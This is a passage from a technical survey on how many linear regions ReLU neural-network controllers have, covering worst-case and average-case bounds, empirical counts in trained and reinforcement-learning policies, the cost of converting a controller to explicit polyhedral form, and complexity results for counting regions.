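The bound also depends on the order of the layers. Suppose a controller has six inputs and 64 neurons in two layers. If the first layer has two neurons and the second has 62, every later boundary depends only on the first layer's two outputs, and the bound is 2,081, the same as the limit for a single layer of 64 neurons with two inputs. Swapping the two layer sizes raises the bound to about 274 million. Serra and colleagues call this a bottleneck effect, and they found a similar asymmetry in the region counts of small trained image classifiers. But moving neurons towards the input does not always raise the bound. With four inputs, the bound is 47 for layers of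 3, 2 and 1 neurons and 46 for layers of 4, 1 and 1.

For a typical controller with few states, the bound of Serra and colleagues is no lower than the product bound. The two are equal if every layer except the last has at least 2n₀ neurons, because n_l − j_l then never falls below n₀. For two layers of 32 neurons, they agree up to 16 inputs. The input is already the narrowest point in such a network, so an engineer who wants a bottleneck to reduce the count has to make an early layer less than twice as wide as the state vector, and probably much narrower.

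### When a single layer can have more regions

When there are many inputs, the growth rate found by Raghu and colleagues misleadingly suggests that deeper networks are always worse for conversion, because it ignores the lost dimensions. If N neurons form L equal layers, the rate becomes (N/L)^(L·n₀), which increases with L until each layer has fewer than three neurons.

Serra and colleagues compare L layers of n neurons with one layer of Ln neurons and prove that the single layer has the higher maximum number of linear regions whenever n₀ ≥ Ln. With that many inputs, the single layer can realise all 2^(Ln) activation patterns, but the deep network cannot, because where most first-layer neurons are off, too few dimensions remain for the second layer to realise all its patterns. As L grows, the ratio of the deep network's maximum to the single layer's approaches zero.

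For two layers, the reversal comes earlier, as soon as n₀ exceeds the width of the first layer and is at least the width of the second. Two layers of eight neurons have at most 39,203 regions for any number of inputs, while one layer of 16 neurons can have 50,643 with nine inputs and 65,536 with 16 or more. With two inputs, however, the two-layer network can have at least 925 regions, compared with at most 137 for the single layer.

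Serra and colleagues had applications such as image recognition in mind, where inputs can easily outnumber the neurons in a layer. This is rare in controllers. Even a HalfCheetah controller with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons is far too wide for their result to apply. With two to six state variables and layers of ordinary width, adding depth steeply raises the worst-case count.

### The size of the decision tree

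The same product limits the size of an equivalent decision tree. Chang and colleagues state their theorem for controllers that choose among a finite number of actions, a. They count the input and output layers in the depth. With L hidden layers of n neurons, their bound on the number of nodes becomes

2^a · R(n, n₀)^L,

or roughly 2^a · (n^n₀/n₀!)^L when n is much larger than n₀.

The proof bounds the number of open branches layer by layer down the tree. After the first-layer tests, each open branch corresponds to one cell of a hyperplane arrangement, so there are at most R(n, n₀) open branches. Each further hidden layer splits every open branch into at most R(n, n₀) branches, as in the product bound, so at most R(n, n₀)^L are open after the last hidden layer.

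The argmax then splits each of these branches into at most 2^(a−1) leaves, because each comparison of two action scores eliminates one action and at most a − 1 comparisons in a row leave only one. A binary tree has fewer than twice as many nodes as leaves, which gives the factor 2^a.

Chang and colleagues describe the size of the tree as polynomial in the width of the largest hidden layer, in contrast to earlier exact conversions whose worst-case size was exponential in the width. This is correct if the numbers of inputs, actions and layers are fixed, but the degree of the polynomial is n₀·L, the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. For a controller with two inputs and two hidden layers, the bound grows as the fourth power of the width. With six inputs it grows as the twelfth power, and adding a third hidden layer raises that to the eighteenth. Knowing that the bound is polynomial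 in the width is therefore little help in judging whether a particular conversion is practical, and it doesn't cover the effect of adding state variables or layers, since both appear in the exponent.

The factor for the actions is small in common benchmarks, where each region produces at most two leaves with two actions and at most four with three. For a controller with 20 actions, the theorem allows 524,288 leaves per region, but this bound is loose when there are few inputs. Twenty actions form 190 pairs, so at most 190 hyperplanes separate their scores within a region. In two dimensions, these hyperplanes create at most R(190, 2) = 18,146 cells, which also limits the number of leaves per region. For a fixed input dimension n₀, this bound also grows polynomially with the number of actions, with degree 2n₀.

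One of the MountainCar controllers of Chang and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three actions. The theorem's argument limits its tree to 4 × 279,841 leaves, about 1.1 million. The tree for a CartPole controller with four inputs, two layers of eight neurons and two actions can have at most 53,138 leaves. This limit is lower, despite the CartPole controller having twice as many inputs, because its layers are narrower.

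### Using the ceiling

An upper bound holds for all weights, so an engineer can apply it before training. If the bound for an architecture is below the number of regions that a converter can handle, every controller with that architecture is convertible. With two equal hidden layers and a limit of a million regions, the bound guarantees conversion for layers of up to 44 neurons with two inputs, 18 with three, 12 with four and 10 with five. The permitted width stays at 10 for more inputs, because the dimensions lost in the first layer keep two layers of ten neurons to at most 616,666 regions for any number of inputs. Under the same limit, a single layer could have 1,413 neurons with two inputs and 31 with six, compared with 44 and 10 per layer when there are two layers.

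Like the single-layer formula, this guarantee has no cutoff at six dimensions. A controller with 50 inputs and two layers of ten neurons is certain to stay within the budget, while one with three inputs and two layers of 32 neurons might exceed it.

Conversion may still succeed when the bound exceeds the budget, because the actual number of polyhedra can be much smaller. Robinson and colleagues' damped-pendulum network has layers of 15 and 5 neurons. Its product bound is 121 × 16 = 1,936, about 17 times the 116 polyhedra they found.

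The sawtooth shows how a network can fall so far short of its bound. It has 12 regions for x > 0 when the second layer switches at s = ¼, ½ and ¾, because each stroke passes all three values. If training changes h₂ to max(0, 1.4x − 1.4), the second stroke falls only to 0.6 before the third begins. The second and third strokes then pass ¾ but miss ¼ and ½, which reduces the number of regions from 12 to 8. With more layers the losses multiply, because later layers also make fewer cuts in a stroke that covers only part of the interval.

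Small changes to the weights do not reduce the count in this example. It stays at 12 as long as the second stroke falls below ¼, which it does if the coefficient of x in h₂ is 1.8 instead of 2 and its switching point stays at x = 1. Montúfar and colleagues note that, in general, regions have positive volume and so survive sufficiently small changes to the weights. Random weights therefore have a positive chance of producing a network with a very high count, though Montúfar and colleagues add that the chance may be very small. Raghu and colleagues see no evidence that training on data ever leads to functions like the ones these hand-built weights produce.

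The gap between the worst-case count and the actual count comes mainly from depth, because a network with several layers needs coordinated folding to come near its maximum, while a single-layer network does not. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the average count at random initialisation is at most about the total number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, so the exponent does not depend on depth.

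## What random and trained networks actually reach

Hanin and Rolnick state their bound on the average count for the regions that meet a given cube in the input space. If the cube's sides are longer than a certain minimum and the network has at least as many hidden neurons N as inputs n₀, the expected number of regions is at most

vol(cube) · (T·N)^n₀ / n₀!.

Sixty-four neurons thus have the same bound in one layer as in four, provided that the constant T is the same.

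The theorem covers networks with one output and no shared weights, whose weights and biases come from continuous distributions. Two further conditions determine T. The size of the gradient of each neuron's weighted sum, and the higher powers of that size, must have bounded averages at every input. The probability density of each bias, given all the weights and the other biases, must also stay below a fixed limit. T is therefore large if neurons respond steeply to the input or if their biases cluster around particular values.

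### Why depth drops out of the exponent

With one input, regions are intervals, and at each endpoint some neuron switches on or off. Let z(x) be a neuron's weighted sum without its own random bias b. The neuron switches where z(x) crosses −b. As x moves a short distance dx, z moves by |z′(x)|dx, and the chance that it crosses −b is at most |z′(x)|dx times the maximum density of b. Over an interval, the expected number of switches per neuron is therefore at most the interval's length times the average |z′(x)| times that maximum density.

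Suppose the slopes average 1, the levels are uniform between −2 and 2 (a density of ¼) and the interval has length 2. Each neuron then switches at most 0.5 times on average, so 96 neurons create at most 49 regions on average on the interval, however they are arranged in layers.

A neuron in a late layer can have a weighted sum with many bends, but it adds many regions only if that sum crosses the same level many times. Either the sum swings over a wide range, which takes steep slopes, or it oscillates in a narrow band and the bias happens to lie in that band. In the sawtooth network, slopes triple with each layer, so those in the fifth layer are 81 times as steep as those in the first. Its exponential region count is consistent with the theorem because T also grows exponentially.

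The usual random initialisation prevents this growth. It draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, which keeps the average squared gradient the same from layer to layer. For L layers of n neurons, the limit on the gradients then depends only on the ratio L/n, which is small in wide networks.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) also show in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the exceptions are fragile. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network with 2^m teeth and only 3m + 4 neurons, most of the structure disappeared.

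### From boundaries to regions

With more inputs, each neuron contributes a bent surface instead of a few points, and the same reasoning bounds the surface's expected area. It also bounds the expected size of the intersections where the surfaces of k neurons meet. There are C(N, k) groups of k neurons, so this expected size, per unit of volume, is at most C(N, k) times the kth power of a constant. More than n₀ surfaces almost never share a point, so only k ≤ n₀ matters.

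The proof then counts corners, since each region, cut off at the sides of the cube, is a bounded polyhedron and must have at least one. A corner is a point where k surfaces meet on a k-dimensional face of the cube, with k ranging from 0 at the cube's own corners to n₀ in its interior. At most 2^k regions touch such a point, because each of the k neurons can be on or off nearby. When N is large, most corners lie inside the cube, where n₀ surfaces meet, and the number of groups of n₀ neurons that can produce them is C(N, n₀), or about N^n₀/n₀!.

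The method overcounts the regions of the hand-worked network with three neurons. In the square between −1 and 0.8, the four corners touch one region each, the six points where a line meets an edge touch two each, and the one crossing touches four. Adding these gives an upper bound of 4 + 12 + 4 = 20 regions, but there are only five. Such overcounting makes the bound's constant too large but doesn't change the power of N.

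### A usable estimate

T absorbs all such factors, so the theorem gives only a growth rate. To estimate the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick suggest treating all the hidden neurons as if they were in one layer, which gives R(N, n₀) regions over the whole input space. Inside any region of the earlier layers, a new neuron's boundary is a hyperplane, and at initialisation the distribution of its direction is the same in every layer. Each neuron should therefore add the same number of regions on average, whichever layer it is in. This argument is a heuristic for wide layers and treats the neurons within a layer as independent.

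The table applies it to three layers of 32 neurons, an architecture that appears in several of the experiments below.

| Inputs n₀ | Typical count, estimated as R(96, n₀) | Worst-case bound R(32, n₀)³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,657 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 3 | 147,537 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 3,469,497 | 7.1 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 64,593,561 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | 991,641,865 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The estimate removes most of the growth in the number of regions that comes from depth, but almost none of the growth that comes from additional inputs. If it is right, the largest width that keeps a single layer below a million regions for a given number of inputs is also the limit on the total number of neurons in a deep network. For example, two layers of 32 neurons would typically stay below a million regions with four inputs but not with six.

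### Counts before and during training

Both papers by Hanin and Rolnick include experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. Listing all the regions of a 784-dimensional space is infeasible, so they counted regions exactly along lines and within planes.

Hanin and Rolnick found almost exactly one region per neuron at initialisation along lines through the origin and a training image. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Along a line, a network behaves like one with a single input, so three layers of 64 neurons could in principle produce 65³ = 274,625 regions, compared with 192 at one region per neuron. The average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary also stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number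 of neurons.

Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in planes through the origin and two training images. They trained several architectures ten times each, including one with three layers of 20 neurons. The counts started near N²/2 and again dipped and recovered during training, without growing exponentially.

These results support the claim about depth, but they test the exponent only for one and two dimensions. A plane through a 784-dimensional space has about N²/2 regions because the plane is two-dimensional.

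Wang, in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, counted over the full input space for seven inputs, although with only ten hidden neurons. He merged neighbouring regions that share an affine law, so his figures are for affine pieces. The means over 5,000 random networks per arrangement depend strongly on depth, but in the opposite direction from the worst-case bounds:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Mean number of affine pieces |
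|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 648 |
| 7, 3 | 617 |
| 5, 5 | 297 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 182 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 109 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | 31 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

A single layer of ten neurons would have 968 regions. The single-layer estimate is therefore too high for very narrow networks, where neurons easily become inactive. A neuron never switches on if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Behind a layer of two neurons, this happens with probability 1/8, and with enough such layers the whole output often becomes constant.

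Wang then trained the same arrangements to separate two interleaved spirals. Networks with layers of 8 and 2 neurons that reached at least 90% accuracy averaged 564 pieces, down from 648. Those with five layers of two neurons averaged 14.6, up from 8. Training narrowed the gap between shallow and deep networks only slightly.

### Trying to force more regions

Digit recognition may not need many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick looked for tasks that would benefit from more. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, so that a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise individual images. The number of regions along a line, about 96 at the start, rose only slightly with the proportion of random labels.

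They also trained this architecture to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The network started with about 4,608 regions (96²/2), and the number grew by a small constant factor as it memorised more points. Training failed on the largest set of points. Learning rates other than the standard 10⁻³ gave fewer regions, and a rate of 10⁻² prevented learning. Larger initial weights gave somewhat more regions at a given accuracy but made high accuracy harder to reach.

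In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a network needs to learn a function with a known number of pieces. They trained networks with one input and three layers of equal width on piecewise-affine targets. For 16 pieces, the worst-case formula does not rule out a network with five neurons, but the smallest network that learned the target had 144. No network learned the targets with 24 or 32 pieces, not even the largest, which had 192 neurons. Gradient training evidently does not find the coordinated folds that would let a small deep network suffice.

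### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Image classifiers are a poor stand-in for controllers, whose actions affect their later inputs. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues trained controllers for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a controller (called a policy) improves by trial and error according to a reward. They trained 18 policy architectures with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four layers, mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

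They connected the successive states of an episode with straight segments and computed exactly where each neuron switches along them. This gives the number of transitions between regions. Dividing this number by the path's length and by N gives a density that can be compared across networks.

For HalfCheetah, the number of transitions between regions along the final policy's path rose by only about 50% over two million training steps. The density of transitions was the same to within about 30% for all architectures, and slightly higher in deeper networks. Paths produced by random actions had densities in the same range, so the policy does not appear to concentrate its regions around the states it visits, and a converter cannot assume that the rest of the input space is simpler.

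The 50% rise does not generalise to all training methods. In policies trained with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, density started high, dropped quickly, then rose again. Networks trained to imitate finished HalfCheetah policies had lower densities and showed no general increase. Cohan and colleagues suspect that initialisation explains part of the difference. Their PPO networks start with all hidden biases at zero. This violates the theorem's condition on biases, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting biases to zero never increases the total number of regions.

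None of this gives the size of a converted HalfCheetah controller, which has 17 inputs. In a single layer of 64 neurons, a straight line crosses each neuron's hyperplane at most once, so it meets at most 65 regions, however many inputs there are. With 17 inputs, the layer has about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ regions if the hyperplanes are in general position, but only 65 if they are all parallel. The same count along a line could therefore correspond to a converted controller with 65 records or to one too large to store in practice.

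A line count measures how densely boundaries are packed in one direction. Estimating the number of regions from it requires assuming that boundaries run in all directions and raising the density to the power n₀. If the density rose by 50% in every direction throughout a 17-dimensional domain, the number of regions would rise by a factor of about 1.5¹⁷, or nearly 1,000. Cohan and colleagues' data cover only the chosen paths, so they cannot establish or rule out such a rise.

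### Harder tasks can leave fewer regions

Qi and colleagues counted all the regions in a square or cube with coordinates from −1 to 1 while they trained small classifiers. The table shows their results for networks with three layers of 32 neurons.

| Task | Inputs | At initialisation | After training | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two interleaved half-moons | 2 | 1,151 | 1,725 | 100 |
| Five concentric classes | 2 | 1,154 | 2,505 | 100 |
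| 500 points with random labels | 2 | 1,151 | 4,229 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 points with random labels | 2 | 1,152 | 41 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 points with random labels | 3 | 12,656 | 12,209 | 100 |
| 100,000 points with random labels | 3 | 12,657 | 6,163 | 100 |

They call the drop in regions for large sets of random labels expressivity saturation. It is unlikely to help with conversion, because in the most extreme cases the network also failed to learn a useful decision boundary. Where the task was learnable, training increased the number of regions. A working controller is more likely to resemble the half-moon classifier than the network that fell to 41 regions.

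The drop also depends on the training set-up. With 5,000 random points, the network had 452 regions after 10,000 epochs under the standard settings and 962 with a different optimiser. The reported variation between seeds also deserves some caution, because the counts at initialisation have standard deviations of only zero to four. Five independently initialised networks should differ more than that, so the seeds may not have changed the initial weights.

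The initial counts are the most useful for judging the effect of state dimension. With the same hidden layers, going from two inputs to three multiplied the number of regions by 11. The single-layer formula predicts a factor of 32 over the whole space, but many of the additional crossings lie outside the cube.

### Controllers with unusual weights

A particular controller can exceed the average count for random networks. Since counts are positive, at most one network in ten at initialisation can have ten times the average or more. The same limit applies to trained networks relative to their own average, because their weights depend on the random initial weights and data order, but that average may be higher. Hanin and Rolnick concede that the constants T depends on are not guaranteed in advance to stay bounded during training.

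The theorem is also of little use for a finished controller with fixed weights. Adding a little random noise to the weights and biases would make the theorem apply, but the bound would be very large. Noise spread over an interval of width 0.01 has a density of 100, and T grows in proportion to this density. With six inputs, the bound is therefore 100⁶, or a trillion, times larger than for biases spread over an interval of width one.

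Control tasks could produce large gradients, because a controller that must switch abruptly between full thrust in opposite directions needs a steep response. Training may achieve this with large weights in the hidden layers, which pack boundaries more densely into the operating range but do not necessarily create new ones. For example, multiplying all the biases by the same factor only enlarges or shrinks the pattern of regions, and Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that scaling all the weights also leaves the total number of regions roughly unchanged. With one hidden layer, the total can never exceed R(n, n₀), so steep gradients can at most bring existing regions into the operating range.

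Deeper networks have no such guarantee, and a designer can produce exceptions deliberately. The initialisation method in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* is meant to do this, and a 2025 version of the paper extends the aim to training. Ordinary training can also produce substantially different regions at similar test accuracy, depending on the optimisation technique, according to work by Zhang and Wu (2020) that Qi and colleagues cite.

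The trained networks counted so far nevertheless stay close to or below the estimate. Robinson and colleagues' pendulum network has 116 polyhedra, against an estimate of R(20, 2) = 211. For three layers of 32 neurons, the largest increase Qi and colleagues report is from 1,151 regions to 4,341 with 500 random points, which is just below the 4,657 estimated for the whole plane.

That increase corresponds to roughly a doubling of the boundary density. Doubling the density multiplies the number of regions by about four with two inputs, which a converter can usually handle, but by about 64 with six inputs. The same departure from typical weights could therefore determine whether a six-input network can be converted.

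## The cost of finding and storing each region

A converter needs computing time and memory for every region, and it needs more of both per region as the network grows. The total time is roughly the number of regions times the number of linear programs per region times the time to solve one linear program. Each factor corresponds to a step of Reachable Polyhedral Marching, the algorithm that Vincent and Schwager use for conversion.

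### Marching from region to region

The algorithm starts at any input that does not lie on a switching boundary and evaluates the network there to get a first activation pattern. It then uses this pattern and the weight matrices to compute one inequality per hidden neuron.

Most of these inequalities are usually redundant. To test an inequality a·x ≤ b, the algorithm solves a linear program that maximises a·x subject to the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most b, the others imply this inequality, and the algorithm discards it. This takes up to one linear program per hidden neuron in each region.

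In region 000 of the hand-worked network, this test removes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, because the other two inequalities already keep x₁ + x₂ at or below zero. Removing it shortens the record and also avoids flipping the third neuron, which would produce the empty pattern 001. Each remaining inequality is a face with another region on the other side.

Next, the algorithm crosses each face and finds the activation pattern on the other side. Flipping only the neuron that created the face can give the wrong pattern, because later neurons may switch at the same place. Suppose the first layer contains max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁). A second-layer neuron that receives their difference, x₁, also switches along x₁ = 0, while one that receives their sum, |x₁|, stays on. Vincent and Schwager prove that only neurons whose inequality coincides with the shared face, or has become 0 ≤ 0, can change. For each of these,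 the algorithm chooses the state whose inequality holds on the far side.

With weights and biases in general position, exactly one neuron switches at each face. In controllers without biases, several neurons often switch at the same face. For example, if the only active first-layer neuron switches off, every second-layer neuron receives zero and is off too.

In the last step, the algorithm compares the new pattern with those it has already processed and those on its waiting list, and adds it to the waiting list if it matches none of them. When the list is empty, the conversion is complete, because a path through shared faces connects any two regions.

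The algorithm starts from the triangle 110 in the hand-worked network and finds 010, 100 and 111, then finds 000, 011 and 101 from these. It solves 21 linear programs, three for each of the seven regions, and discards three inequalities. Each of the other 18 defines a face that the algorithm crosses, but only six of the crossings reach a new region.

### Multiplying out the cost

A network with L layers of n neurons has N = nL hidden neurons, so each region takes up to N linear programs. Each program has n₀ variables and up to N − 1 constraints. An interior-point solver, one of the standard types, needs on the order of N·n₀² arithmetic operations per iteration for a problem of this shape. The total is therefore roughly

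number of regions × N × N·n₀² × number of iterations.

The computation per region grows with the square of the width, the depth (both through N²) and the input dimension n₀. Only the number of regions, typically about N^n₀/n₀!, has n₀ in an exponent. The total computation therefore grows as N^(n₀+2)·n₀²/n₀! if the number of iterations stays roughly constant. In the worst case, the number of regions grows as n^(L·n₀), so the depth L is also in the exponent.

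Computing the inequalities takes much less arithmetic than solving the linear programs. For six inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the matrix products take about 12,000 multiplications per region, while a single iteration of all 96 linear programs takes about 330,000.

The next table shows the totals for three layers of 32 neurons, using the single-layer estimate R(96, n₀) for the number of regions. The rate of 10,000 linear programs per second is an assumption. The records still include redundant inequalities and have one action component, with eight bytes per number.

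| Inputs n₀ | Estimated regions | Linear programs, 96 per region | Time at 10,000 per second | Memory for the patterns | Storage for the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,657 | 447,000 | 45 seconds | 56 kB | 11 MB |
| 3 | 147,537 | 14 million | 24 minutes | 1.8 MB | 460 MB |
| 4 | 3.5 million | 333 million | 9 hours | 42 MB | 13 GB |
| 5 | 65 million | 6.2 billion | 7 days | 780 MB | 300 GB |
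| 6 | 992 million | 95 billion | 110 days | 12 GB | 5.4 TB |

Marching needs less memory than storage because it does not have to keep finished regions in memory. Vincent and Schwager note that the algorithm can send each polyhedron and its control law to external storage as soon as it has computed them, and needs only the region's activation pattern, one bit per neuron, to continue.

A converter can avoid many of the linear programs. For a single layer in general position, the other N − 1 hyperplanes cut each hyperplane into R(N − 1, n₀ − 1) pieces, and each piece is a face of two regions. The average number of faces per region is therefore 2N·R(N − 1, n₀ − 1)/R(N, n₀), which is always less than 2n₀. With 96 neurons, this average is just under 4 for two inputs and just under 12 for six, so about 84 of the 96 inequalities in a typical six-input region are redundant.

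Vincent and Schwager found that a bounding-box heuristic could identify as many as 90% of the redundant inequalities. The heuristic uses 2n₀ linear programs to find the smallest box around the region, then discards every inequality that holds throughout the box. At that rate, with six inputs, about 20 inequalities would remain to be tested individually, and a region would need about 32 linear programs instead of 96. This would reduce the 110 days in the table to 37. Storing only the essential inequalities would reduce the 5.4 terabytes to about 0.7.

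### A proven bound for one hidden layer

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives a similar formula as a theorem. Its algorithm lists the regions of a single layer by reverse search, which Avis and Fukuda published in 1996. Reverse search gives every region except the first a unique parent among its neighbours, so it can walk through the regions as a tree without storing a list of visited patterns. It finds the patterns that occur without trying all 2^N, and needs at most on the order of n₀·N^(n₀+1)/n₀! linear programs, or about n₀·N for each of N^n₀/n₀! regions.

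Verification then adds one linear program per region for each inequality in the specification. For a requirement such as "the action stays below 5", the program maximises the action over the region and compares the result with 5. For a linear plant, the same program can check whether the next state stays in a given polyhedron. With m action components and s inequalities in the specification, the theorem bounds the running time by a constant times

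s · m · n₀² · N^(n₀+2)/n₀!

multiplied by the cost of one linear program. The extra factor of m·n₀·N comes from computing the affine law on each region. The proof multiplies this by the number of linear programs, although the algorithm does the two tasks one after the other, so the bound overstates the power of N.

### Splitting layer by layer

The converter of Robinson and colleagues processes the network one layer at a time. Within each layer, it takes the neurons one by one and uses a linear program to test whether each neuron's hyperplane crosses a given region. If so, it splits the region by adding the neuron's inequality to one copy and the reverse inequality to the other. It stores the parent regions in a binary tree and tests them first, because a hyperplane that misses a parent also misses all its descendants.

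In the hand-worked network, the first neuron needs one test, the second three and the third seven, for a total of 11 linear programs, compared with 21 for marching. The resulting records contain 20 inequalities. Two are redundant, and finding them would take up to 20 more linear programs.

The comparison is similar for a larger network. With four inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the estimate gives 679,121 regions after two layers, and the converter has to test each of them against 32 third-layer neurons. Including the second layer, the total is at least 23 million tests. The upper limit is about 129 million, because each neuron needs at most as many tests as the trees have nodes, and there are fewer than twice as many nodes as current regions. Marching would need up to 333 million linear programs without heuristics, but it would also return the shortest description of every region and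 the connections between neighbours.

Layer-by-layer splitting uses more memory because it must store every current region and its affine map until it has processed the next layer. Vincent and Schwager point out that this method leaves no usable result if the computation stops early.

Robinson and colleagues' timings support the cost formula. For a single layer, running time was roughly proportional to the number of regions found. More inputs made each linear program larger, but the added size had almost no effect on running time. They concluded that the number of solver calls mattered, rather than the size of each problem. They used MATLAB's default solver and expected a faster one, with less preprocessing of each problem, to help considerably.

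For whole networks, the time per region even fell as the number of inputs rose. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the networks they compared. A network with two inputs and three layers of ten neurons might have about as many regions as one with four inputs and two layers of five. The single-layer estimate gives similar counts for the two, 466 and 386. But the first network has 30 neurons and the second has only ten, so each region of the first takes more tests. An additional state variable therefore slows conversion by adding regions, and adds very little to the work of processing each one.

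### Faces and corners

A converter can also describe a bounded polyhedron by its corners. It can then test whether a neuron's boundary crosses a region by evaluating the neuron's weighted sum at every corner, without solving a linear program. The boundary crosses the region if the sum is positive at some corners and negative at others. The new corners lie on the edges whose ends have opposite signs. This is fast in the plane, where a polygon has as many corners as sides.

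The number of corners can grow much faster with dimension than the number of faces. A box in n₀ dimensions has 2n₀ faces, two per coordinate, but 2^n₀ corners, one for each combination of upper and lower limits. It also has n₀·2^(n₀−1) edges. With six inputs, the box has 12 faces, 64 corners and 192 edges, and with 17 it has 34 faces, 131,072 corners and more than a million edges.

The regions of a hyperplane arrangement resemble boxes on average, though not all polyhedra do. A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, has n₀ + 1 faces and n₀ + 1 corners, and some other polyhedra have far more faces than corners. If N hyperplanes are in general position, there are C(N, n₀) points where n₀ of them meet, and each point is a corner of 2^n₀ regions. The average region therefore has 2^n₀·C(N, n₀)/R(N, n₀) corners, where R(N, n₀) is the number of regions. For 96 neurons and six inputs, this is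 about 60 corners, compared with 12 faces. For a layer of 64 neurons and HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, it is about 86,000 corners, compared with 33 faces.

An inequality description has at most N rows plus the limits of the operating range, whatever the dimension, which is why marching and layer-by-layer splitting both use inequalities. With two to six inputs, the choice between inequalities and corners matters less than the exponential growth in corners suggests. At six inputs, a corner list is about five times as long as a face list, while there are already hundreds of millions of regions. Corner lists would become a serious obstacle with 17 inputs, but by then there are too many regions to list in any form.

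### More processors and newer methods

Conversion is easy to divide among processors because later layers split each region independently of the others. Robinson and colleagues ran it nearly six times faster on six cores. In *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024), Drammis, Berwick and colleagues present a layer-by-layer framework that uses existing geometric algorithms to list the regions of each arrangement and distributes the work over many processors. In their experiments, running time grew linearly with the number of regions, and they call parallelism critical for anything beyond toy networks.

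Drammis and colleagues' implementation covers networks with no more first-layer neurons than inputs, where nearly all the 2^n activation patterns of the n first-layer neurons occur. A controller with six state variables and 32 first-layer neurons has more neurons than inputs, and they only sketch algorithms for that case. Their experiments therefore do not show how large an ordinary state-feedback controller parallel conversion can handle.

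Extra processors can raise the limit by a few dimensions. A thousand of them, each solving 10,000 linear programs per second, would cut the time for six inputs from 110 days to less than three hours. With eight inputs, the same network would have about 147 times as many regions, and the thousand processors would need 16 days.

Stargalla and colleagues list several other recent methods. Gaines and Bi's (2026) algorithm moves between neighbouring regions, as marching does. Masden (2025) computes the full combinatorial structure of the regions, and Lezeau and co-authors (2026) return affine pieces as unions of polyhedra. Piwek and co-authors count regions using tropical geometry, in which the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. A method that lists regions must write out each one, so its running time is at least proportional to their number. Only a method that merges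 regions or counts them without listing them could avoid this lower bound.

### Why there is no general shortcut to the count

An engineer would like to know the number of regions before starting a conversion that might take months. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting them exactly is #P-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when each one is easy to check. Here a solution is an activation pattern with a full-dimensional region, which linear programming can check. Because the problem is #P-complete, an efficient way to count regions would make every problem in #P efficiently solvable, which is widely conjectured to be impossible.

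The proof builds on Linial's result about hyperplane arrangements. Each node of a graph gets an input variable, and each edge between nodes i and j gets a neuron that computes max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). An activation pattern then assigns a direction to every edge, from the larger variable to the smaller. A pattern occurs exactly when the directions contain no cycle, because a cycle would require an impossible ordering such as x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁. The number of regions is therefore the number of ways to direct the edges without creating a cycle, and computing that number for an arbitrary graph is #P-complete. The scheduler with six queues was an easy case because every pair of queues had a neuron, which gave 6! = 720 regions.

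The exact-counting result extends to deeper networks, since one can add layers whose neurons are always on. Even for one hidden layer, it is not known whether an efficient method could approximate the number of regions to within a polynomial factor.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is already NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one affine piece. The same question about regions is trivial, because any first-layer neuron with a nonzero input weight creates a second region.

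The proof turns a logical formula with n₀ true-or-false variables into a network with n₀ inputs. Each corner of the unit cube represents one assignment of truth values. The network returns zero everywhere except in small boxes around the corners that satisfy the formula, so it has a single affine piece exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. It is therefore also hard to check whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function, so an engineer who simplifies a controller before converting it has no generally efficient way to confirm that the simplification is exact.

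A third hidden layer can make every satisfying corner contribute exactly 2^n₀ pieces. If k assignments satisfy the formula, the network has 1 + k·2^n₀ open connected pieces, so the count is 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1 + 2^n₀ otherwise. A method that never overestimated the count and never underestimated it by more than a factor of 2^n₀ could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Stargalla and colleagues also prove strong limits on approximation for networks with two hidden layers. These results do not apply to the number of regions that a marching algorithm visits, because a network can have many regions and only one affine piece.

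Stargalla and colleagues also prove a limit that depends directly on the input dimension n₀. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can count the affine pieces of every network with two or more hidden layers in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in n₀. The hypothesis is a standard conjecture that certain logical problems require time exponential in the number of variables.

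Memory is less of an obstacle than time. The paper shows that, for three of its six definitions, counting needs only memory polynomial in the size of the network. A program can go through all 2^N conceivable patterns, test each one and keep only a running total, although this would take far too long in practice.

### Why few inputs can still be easy

The hard cases in these proofs need many inputs, because the graph construction uses one input per node and the logical construction uses one per variable. With six inputs, the graph has at most 15 edges and the formula has only 64 assignments to try, so the proofs do not show that controllers with six state variables are hard to convert.

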